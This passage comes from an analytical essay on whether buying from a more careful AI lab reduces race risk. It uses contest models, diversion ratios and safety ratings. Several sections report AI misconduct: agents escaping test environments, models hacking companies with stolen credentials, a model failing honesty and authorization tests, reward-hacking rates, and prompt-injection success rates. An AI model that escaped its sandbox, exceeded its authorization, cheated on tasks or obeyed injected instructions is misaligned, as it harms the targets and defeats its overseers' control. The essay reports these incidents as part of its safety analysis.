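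The shift works differently if the careful lab starts behind. Moving the prizes from (0.2, 1.8) to (0.5, 1.5) shrinks the rival's prize, but its effort rises from 0.162 to 0.281 because it now has a serious challenger. Total effort roughly doubles. Under a pure shift, the rival's effort rises as long as its prize is more than twice the careful lab's. After that, the rival's effort falls, but total effort keeps rising until the two prizes are equal.

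A single purchase is much smaller than the shifts in the table. If it raises *V*₁ slightly and lowers *V*₂ by *D* times as much, where *D* is the diversion ratio, total effort falls only when

*D* > (*V*₂ ÷ *V*₁)²

When the labs are level, the diversion ratio *D* would have to exceed 1 for a purchase to reduce total effort. Complete diversion (*D* = 1) moves some effort from the rival to the careful lab but leaves the total unchanged. When the careful lab is behind, *D* would have to exceed 1 just to keep total effort from rising, so an ordinary purchase, where *D* is at most 1, always increases it.

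Company valuations give rough estimates of the prizes, *V*₁ for Anthropic and *V*₂ for OpenAI. In April 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion, according to WTOP News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (2026). At those values, *D* would have had to exceed 5. By November the valuations were $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, which lowers the threshold to about 0.69. The true threshold for November is probably higher, because a valuation already includes the lab's chance of winning and so exaggerates the difference between the prizes. The earlier estimates of *D* for firms buying AI for the first time ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so buying Claude in late 2026 could either raise or lower total effort.

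These results assume that each lab can afford whatever effort it thinks worthwhile, which may not be true of OpenAI, and that the labs are equally good at turning money into progress. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews work showing that a player who gets more from each unit of effort can make up for valuing the prize less. A lab with less to win but better researchers may therefore already be level with its rival. The model measures only effort, so it can't show whether a lab under pressure also becomes less careful.

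### How a close race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety directly. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's project succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where another team's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

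Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* − Δ is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), or

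*s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 gives 40%.

If sales help a lab become more capable, a careful lab that is already ahead can take more precautions when it takes sales from a rival. If the careful lab is behind, its gains lead the rival to cut precautions, and the danger is greatest when the two labs are equally capable. In the contest model, too, total effort is highest between equals.

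The pattern disappears if teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same safety level, so moving capability from one team to another doesn't change the danger, though having fewer teams still reduces it. Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that every team has the same goals and the same fear of disaster, so no team is careful by nature. For a buyer who believes Anthropic would keep its precautions even in a close race, which lab is ahead matters more than the size of its lead.

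In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices paid more right away but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When both players had last chosen Safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter.

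That last result is weak. It was statistically significant in just one of the two full versions of the analysis, and the researchers looked for it only after the data failed to support their pre-registered hypotheses. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead slightly increased the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the other labs too. The experiment makes it plausible that a lab losing ground would take more risks, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many more.

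### Competition and research spending

How many sales a lab takes from its rivals also depends on how willing customers are to switch, and that willingness can affect how much labs spend on research. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) used patents and profit margins for 311 UK-listed firms from 1973 to 1994 and found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

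Their explanation depends on whether firms are level. When two level firms compete hard on price, neither earns much, so each has a lot to gain from getting ahead. A firm that is behind earns little anyway. Its reward for catching up is a place in that same low-profit competition, so tougher competition discourages it. In their model, the research intensities are

level firm: *n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2*cπ*) − *h*

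laggard: *n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2*π*) − *h* − *n*₀

where *π* is the leader's profit, *h* is how easily a laggard can copy the leader, and *c* measures competition, from 0.5 (level firms collude fully) to 1 (they don't collude at all). If *π* is 0.5 and copying is impossible, moving from full collusion to full competition raises each level firm's research from 0.71 to 1.00 and lowers the laggard's from 0.52 to 0.41.

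One person's subscription doesn't change *c*. A campaign that persuades thousands of people to compare labs and switch readily might change it, whichever lab they choose. If the model is right, such customers would push Anthropic and OpenAI to do more research if the two are roughly level. They would discourage research at a lab that was well behind.

However, leaders in this model do no research, because a laggard automatically copies the leader's old technology whenever the leader advances. Leading AI labs clearly do research. The data also come from ordinary industries, where more innovation was usually good. The distinction between level firms and laggards is more useful here than the position of the peak.

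### When a bigger market doesn't speed up the race

Growth looks dangerous in the contest model because only the cost of effort holds labs back. The model omits fear of a catastrophe, which can also hold them back, and labs have more to lose from a catastrophe as the market grows.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance their capabilities at any speed from zero to full. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If profits doubled at every level of capability, neither firm would change its behaviour, because the profits lost in a disaster would double too.

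What matters instead is how much *further* progress would add to profits. Starting level with the safety threshold, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever when the effective disaster rate is at least

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

where *α* − *β* is how fast both firms' profits grow if they race together. If safety advances at half of full speed and profits would grow by 4% a year, that rate is 2% a year. Pacing can still fail above this rate, since each firm may hope to get ahead while the other holds back. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing survives.

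In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader may pause. A careful lab can therefore pause when it is ahead, and diverting money from its rival may lengthen the pause by slowing the rival down. If the careful lab is behind, it gives a less careful leader a reason to resume sooner.

The effect of growth also depends on who gets the new business. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each have a business worth *B*, which they keep if there is no catastrophe, and that compete for an extra prize, Π, which goes to the commercial leader. In the model, increasing *B* and Π in the same proportion doesn't change how fast labs go. They speed up if only Π grows and slow down if only *B* grows.

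Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth three times *B*. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, a running total of catastrophe risk, by at least 0.083. If *B* doubled and the prize stayed the same, the required reduction would fall to about 0.058. In this model, new Claude customers who would stay with Anthropic whoever led the market therefore slow the race, while those who will switch to whichever lab has the best model next year speed it up.

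Losing a competitor entirely has a larger effect in the model. Three labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two labs take about 28 months, with a 53% chance. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, since Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario. The model also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race, so it can't show how a lost sale affects a lab's budget.

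### OpenAI's turn to coding and business customers

In March 2026, as Anthropic was winning most of the spending by firms new to AI, OpenAI's leaders were finalizing a plan to focus on coding and business users. Mint's *OpenAI to cut back on side projects*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal report, says that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call". She also said the company was "very much acting as if it's a code red", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* (2026). She then said that declaring "codes for everything" didn't make much sense. That remark suggests OpenAI had raised similar alarms before, but it doesn't show which competitors had prompted them or how OpenAI had responded.

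Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the Associated Press in April that the company gave up Sora partly to leave enough computing power for its next frontier model. According to iFeng's Chinese summary, *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), TIME reported in August that OpenAI had concentrated computing power and staff on its coding tool, Codex. In the TIME report, Sam Altman admitted that the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both its products and *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a model.

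This is good evidence that Anthropic's success influenced OpenAI's priorities, because an OpenAI executive told her staff so. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* calls Anthropic's rise the immediate trigger. But OpenAI had other reasons to change course. Sora's usage had stopped growing, both labs were preparing to go public, and most ChatGPT users paid nothing, though serving them required expensive computing. By Friar's account, business customers already supplied 40% of revenue, up from about 20% in 2024. Even if Anthropic had been doing badly, OpenAI might have made the same decision somewhat later.

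The episode is weaker evidence about lost sales in particular. OpenAI's revenue was growing, and many of Anthropic's new customers were still paying OpenAI or had never paid it. Simo was alarmed by a competitor's success, so a Claude purchase could have added to her alarm just as much whether or not it took a sale from OpenAI.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI raced harder overall. Moving chips from a video app to a frontier model probably speeds up the work that most worries people concerned about AI risk, even if total spending stays the same. Figures for OpenAI's research computing before and after March would help settle the question, but the company hasn't published them. These reports also don't describe OpenAI cutting safety work because of Anthropic.

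OpenAI's response probably also depended on why customers preferred Claude. Developers who chose it for its coding tools gave OpenAI a reason to build better coding models. Customers who leave over safety give OpenAI a reason to improve its safety, but only if it knows why they left, which it can't tell from a cancelled subscription alone.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI also slowed down when it had commercial reasons to hurry. By August, Anthropic's run rate was over $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion, according to the figures TIME used. OpenAI paused training of more powerful models after some of its AI agents escaped their test environment. It acknowledged that it hadn't switched on its tool for monitoring the models' reasoning because it had underestimated what they could do. In September it paused training again.

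OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. If a lab that is losing ground always pressed ahead, OpenAI would have released the model.

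Fudenberg and Koh's model offers one explanation, since a serious incident could raise a lab's estimate of the risk enough to make pausing worthwhile. The explanation fits less well if OpenAI was the follower, because the follower keeps racing in the model's pacing equilibrium. But the model ranks firms by capability, not revenue, and it isn't clear which lab was more capable.

Commercial reasons may also have contributed to the delay. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts would care whether the agent stays within its authorization, even if the company never thought about catastrophe. If OpenAI had released the model, it could have lost some of the business customers it had spent the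 year trying to win.

The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after dropping GPT-6.1 and a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The new safeguards may have been ready by then, or OpenAI may have wanted a strong product on sale before investors could buy Anthropic's shares. The pauses show that safety incidents can interrupt a lab that is losing ground, but they don't show whether OpenAI would have waited longer with more revenue and less competition. A better test would compare how long financially stronger and weaker labs pause after similar incidents.

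## Adding up the effects for three kinds of buyer

Buying from the careful lab can take money from its rivals, but investors and suppliers may return some of that money to them. To combine these effects, a buyer can work out how harmful a dollar at the careful lab would have to be for the purchase's harms and benefits to cancel out.

### The break-even rule

Let *h*ₐ be the careful lab's risk weight, the expected harm from one more dollar of revenue there, and let *h*ᵣ be the same figure for its rivals. Each dollar spent with the careful lab adds *h*ₐ of expected harm. It also takes *D* dollars from rivals, where *D* is the diversion ratio, and so removes *D* × *h*ᵣ. The purchase lowers expected harm when

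*h*ₐ ÷ *h*ᵣ < *D*

The left-hand side is the *risk ratio*. Someone who thinks a dollar at Anthropic does half as much harm as a dollar at OpenAI has a risk ratio of 0.5, so buying Claude helps only if more than half of the money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, so two people who put the chance at 1% and 50% can have the same risk ratio and reach the same decision.

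Investor spillover makes the test harder to pass. Suppose rivals raise *b* extra dollars of funding for every dollar of market expansion. Expansion is 1 − *D* of each dollar spent, so rivals get back *b*(1 − *D*). If a dollar from investors does as much harm as a dollar from customers, the rule becomes

*h*ₐ ÷ *h*ᵣ < *D* − *b*(1 − *D*)

With *b* at 0.2, the threshold is 0.52 when *D* is 0.6, 0.16 when *D* is 0.3, and −0.2 when *D* is 0. A risk ratio can be below −0.2 only if *h*ₐ is negative, so when *D* is 0, the purchase helps only if extra revenue at the careful lab reduces risk by enough to outweigh what rivals gain from investors. At this value of *b*, the threshold is negative whenever *D* is below about 0.17.

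The 0.2 is only an illustration. In the earlier example of a $240 subscription, OpenAI raised $6 to $36 more, which makes *b* about 0.03 to 0.15, though other rivals might raise more too.

Anthropic's payments to suppliers lower the threshold again. In the middle estimate, rival developers make 13 cents of profit from each dollar paid to Anthropic and about 7 cents from each dollar paid to OpenAI, so the buyer subtracts another 0.13 − 0.07*D*. More than half of the 13 cents goes to SpaceX, so someone who gives xAI twice OpenAI's risk weight would count the 13 cents as about 20.

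If OpenAI responds to losing customers by racing, moving chips to its most powerful models, each dollar of lost sales removes less harm than *h*ᵣ. Let *r* be the fraction of the benefit that OpenAI's response cancels. Then *D* dollars of lost sales remove only (1 − *r*) × *D* × *h*ᵣ of harm. If *r* is above 1, losing customers makes OpenAI more dangerous. If OpenAI instead tries to win customers back by being more careful, *r* is negative.

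With all of these effects included, the purchase lowers expected harm when

*h*ₐ ÷ *h*ᵣ < (1 − *r*)*D* − *b*(1 − *D*) − (0.13 − 0.07*D*)

The table adds one effect at a time, with *b* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.25.

| *D* | Diversion only | With investors | With suppliers | With racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
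| 0 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Racing matters most to someone who is switching labs, while investors and suppliers matter most to someone who is spending new money.

### What safety ratings and tests show

No one has published a measurement of the risk ratio. The closest thing to an independent rating of the labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for it. These are some of the July grades.

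| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall but tied with OpenAI on a D+ in existential safety, the category closest to what worries most of these buyers.

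These grades can't be soundly converted into a risk ratio. Dividing OpenAI's score by Anthropic's gives 0.86, while comparing how far each lab falls short of a 4.0 gives 0.78. With xAI as the rival, the same two methods give 0.24 and 0.40. Neither method has a theoretical basis, and a lab with twice the grade needn't cause half the harm. The grades also describe each company as a whole, but a risk weight depends on what the company does with one more dollar.

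The experts relied mainly on public information, and the institute acknowledges it couldn't verify what companies reported or assess how well they protect their models from theft. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before most of the year's known incidents came to light.

The labs rank differently in tests of the models themselves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent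 reads, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

A buyer worried about catastrophe cares more about how a lab will handle future, more powerful models than about how often today's models cheat. Still, both the grades and the tests suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to each other than either is to xAI.

### Weakened promises and the incidents of 2026

Written promises have become less useful for telling labs apart. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in February. The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse that change. Because its main rivals also weakened or dropped their pledges, the change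 is a reason to trust Anthropic less, but not clearly a reason to prefer OpenAI.

The incidents don't clearly separate the labs either. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta blamed a misconfigured test for letting its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

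Anthropic did worse than OpenAI by number of victims. But Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its own after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. A lab that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't. xAI isn't on the list, but concluding that it is the safest of the five would be rash given its failing grade.

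### Arguments for a low risk ratio

Anthropic has made some safety choices that probably lost it business. Dario Amodei listed several in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised the company, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the exchange. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws, in February but didn't make them generally available until June. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. He also says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their looser ones.

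A dollar of progress at Anthropic is less dangerous than a dollar of progress at OpenAI if OpenAI would have released those models immediately and with weaker filters. Amodei is not a neutral judge, and he accepts that critics could find an ulterior motive for each decision. But the delay and the filters are better evidence than a pledge because Anthropic actually carried them out.

### Arguments for a high risk ratio

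A careful lab can still do more harm per dollar if it is better at turning money into progress. The risk ratio is roughly

(relative progress per dollar) × (relative danger of that progress)

Suppose a dollar at Anthropic buys 1.5 times as much progress as a dollar at OpenAI, and Anthropic's precautions make each step of progress half as dangerous. The risk ratio is then 0.75. If the precautions remove only a tenth of the danger, the ratio is 1.35, and buying Claude does harm even if every dollar spent on it would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

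The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that Anthropic's progress is especially dangerous because, by concentrating on coding, the company has done more than any other to advance *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago, largely because of help from AI. That supports the charge that Anthropic is accelerating, but a buyer would need the same measurement for OpenAI to know whether Anthropic gets more progress from a dollar than OpenAI does.

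Calvin criticised, among other things, $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. That may be a fair defence of his consistency, but it won't reassure this kind of buyer, because a subscription pays for that ordinary business.

More than 1,000 people have signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November. They say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while quietly weakening its safety pledges. This is a reason to think *h*ₐ is above zero, but the statement doesn't rank Anthropic against OpenAI. One signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the institute whose experts ranked Anthropic first. These positions are consistent, because a company can be safer than its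 rivals and still be unsafe.

Four advocacy groups took a similar position in November when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, alleging that all five knowingly build technology they can't control (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). A ratio near 1 suits anyone who thinks this shared problem matters far more than differences in filters or governance.

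### Arguments for a negative risk ratio

The ratio is negative if extra revenue at Anthropic makes AI safer overall. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how that could happen. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which other labs copy Anthropic's safety methods and adopt its practices to compete for staff. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people do so.

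Most of this argument is about whether Anthropic should exist rather than whether it should have more revenue. OpenAI can copy a published safety method whether Anthropic's run rate is $80 billion or $81 billion. But Amodei also argues that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, so revenue that keeps it ahead could make every lab safer. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The ratio is negative only if the extra influence outweighs the extra speed, and his experience of hiring doesn't show that it does.

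Anthropic's pause in late November is some evidence for his view. The company stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. If strong sales helped Anthropic pause, further sales might help it pause for longer.

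The pause was modest, though. Amodei has proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic is trying 14 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have considered the pause much of a sacrifice.

Another possible benefit is charitable giving. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and a higher valuation could reduce risk if the money paid for good safety research. The Center for AI Safety warns that organisations hoping for the money may avoid criticising Anthropic.

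The ratings and tests fit a modest gap between Anthropic and OpenAI better than a large one, so a ratio of 0.8 is easier to defend than 0.2 when OpenAI is the rival. Someone who believes Anthropic is leading the race towards self-improving AI could reasonably choose a ratio above 1. A negative ratio requires a lot of confidence in Anthropic's influence over other labs, and most of the evidence for that influence comes from Anthropic. A low positive ratio is much more plausible when xAI is the rival.

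### The three buyers

The table gives each buyer's threshold under assumptions that make it low, medium or high. The low case uses 0.3 for *b* and 0.5 for *r*, the medium case uses 0.2 and 0.25, and the high case uses 0.1 and 0. These values are guesses. The supplier estimate stays the same throughout because varying it would change the results by only about 0.1.

| Buyer | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
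| Person replacing ChatGPT with Claude | −0.13 (*D* = 0.35) | 0.59 (*D* = 0.9) | 0.94 (*D* = 1) |
| Firm adding Claude and keeping OpenAI | −0.43 (*D* = 0) | −0.02 (*D* = 0.3) | 0.59 (*D* = 0.7) |
| Firm starting a $10 million coding-agent programme | −0.43 (*D* = 0) | −0.13 (*D* = 0.2) | 0.82 (*D* = 0.9) |

A purchase helps if the buyer's risk ratio is below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.8, it helps in only two of the nine cases, and barely in one of them. At 0.5, it helps in four: the person's middle and high cases and the high case for each firm.

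The person's result depends first on what they would otherwise have paid OpenAI. About a fifth of people who paid only for ChatGPT cancelled within six months. If they left at a steady rate, OpenAI would have lost about a tenth of the payments over that period even without Claude, which gives the middle *D* of 0.9. The low *D* is for someone who pays about three times as much for Claude as they did for ChatGPT, as the average card bills suggested. If the person would have kept ChatGPT and the prices are equal, the result depends on the risk ratio and the racing response, and investors hardly matter.

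For the firm that adds Claude, the result depends most on how much its OpenAI bill would have grown otherwise. Suppose it keeps paying OpenAI $1,000 a month and starts spending another $1,000 on Claude. If the OpenAI bill would have risen to $1,300 without Claude, *D* is 0.3. In the middle case, the threshold is just below zero, so the purchase does harm unless extra money at Anthropic makes AI safer.

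That could change later, because Ramp suggests that firms paying both labs may be trying out Anthropic before settling on one vendor. If this firm drops OpenAI after a year, and its second-year Claude spending would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, *D* over the two years is 0.65. If it settles on OpenAI instead, the trial only added to the market.

The effect of the $10 million programme depends on whether the firm would have started it without Claude. In the middle case, there is a one-in-five chance that the firm would have bought the same programme from OpenAI. *D* would be close to 0.9 if managers had already approved the budget and were choosing between Claude Code and Codex, and close to 0 if an engineer's demonstration of Claude persuaded them to start.

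The programme also matters far more than the person's switch because of its size. At a risk ratio of 0.5, the programme's middle case does as much harm as giving OpenAI another $6.3 million. The person's switch does as much good as taking about $21 a year from OpenAI, so about 300,000 such people would have to switch to offset one year of the programme. These figures assume that Anthropic can serve the programme without turning other customers away.

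### What buyers can change

The table compares the options for the firm that already pays OpenAI. It assumes the firm would spend $1,300 a month if it used one lab, or $1,000 a month with each if it used both. It expresses harm as the dollars of OpenAI revenue that would do the same harm, leaving out investors, suppliers and racing.

| Option | Risk ratio −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
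| OpenAI only | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Both | 800 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| Claude only | −260 | 260 | 650 | 1,560 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At every ratio shown, cancelling the OpenAI contract does less harm than keeping both. Using neither lab does the least harm unless the ratio is negative, but the table doesn't include what the firm would lose by giving up the tools.

A firm that needs both can fix its total budget for frontier labs, so that each extra dollar spent on Claude is a dollar less for other labs. This works only if the budget excludes other software and is no higher than what the firm would have spent on frontier labs without Claude.

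Coding agents can use a lot of tokens without anyone deciding to spend more, so the firm starting from nothing should set a spending limit before it begins. It could test the programme on one team and drop the tasks that don't save enough time. If *h*ₐ is positive, each dollar of wasted Claude use the firm cuts avoids *h*ₐ of harm at no cost to the firm.

An open-weight model may suit some of the work, and the firm pays no frontier lab if it runs the model on its own machines. But these models can be easier to hijack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time. An open-weight model is therefore a better choice for sorting a firm's own documents than for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can change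 company files.

Buyers who leave a lab over safety should tell the lab that's why they left. Amodei says that customers' reasons sometimes influence rivals the way job candidates' reasons do. A large customer can tell its account manager which safety practice would bring it back.

### Common errors

Market share doesn't measure the diversion ratio, which is the fraction of spending on Claude that would otherwise have gone to a given rival. In October, 40.6% of firms on Ramp were OpenAI customers, but that doesn't mean 40.6 cents of each dollar spent on Claude would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. For any one firm, the amount could be the whole dollar or nothing.

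People can also count the same dollar twice. SpaceX receives about 30 cents of each dollar Anthropic earns, but $1 of spending shouldn't be counted as $1.30 of frontier-lab revenue, because most of the 30 cents pays for computing that Anthropic uses, and *h*ₐ already includes the harm from that computing. Only SpaceX's profit, or any extra data centres it builds because of the deal, should count separately. Similarly, a buyer shouldn't add a rise in OpenAI's valuation to the money OpenAI raises because of it.

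The most serious mistake is to assume that a buyer would otherwise have bought from a rival when it would not have. Suppose the firm with the $10 million programme assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. With a risk ratio of 0.5 and the middle values for everything else, it would conclude that choosing Claude does as much good as taking $1.9 million from OpenAI. If the firm would in fact have had no programme at all, choosing Claude does as much harm as giving OpenAI another $8.3 million.
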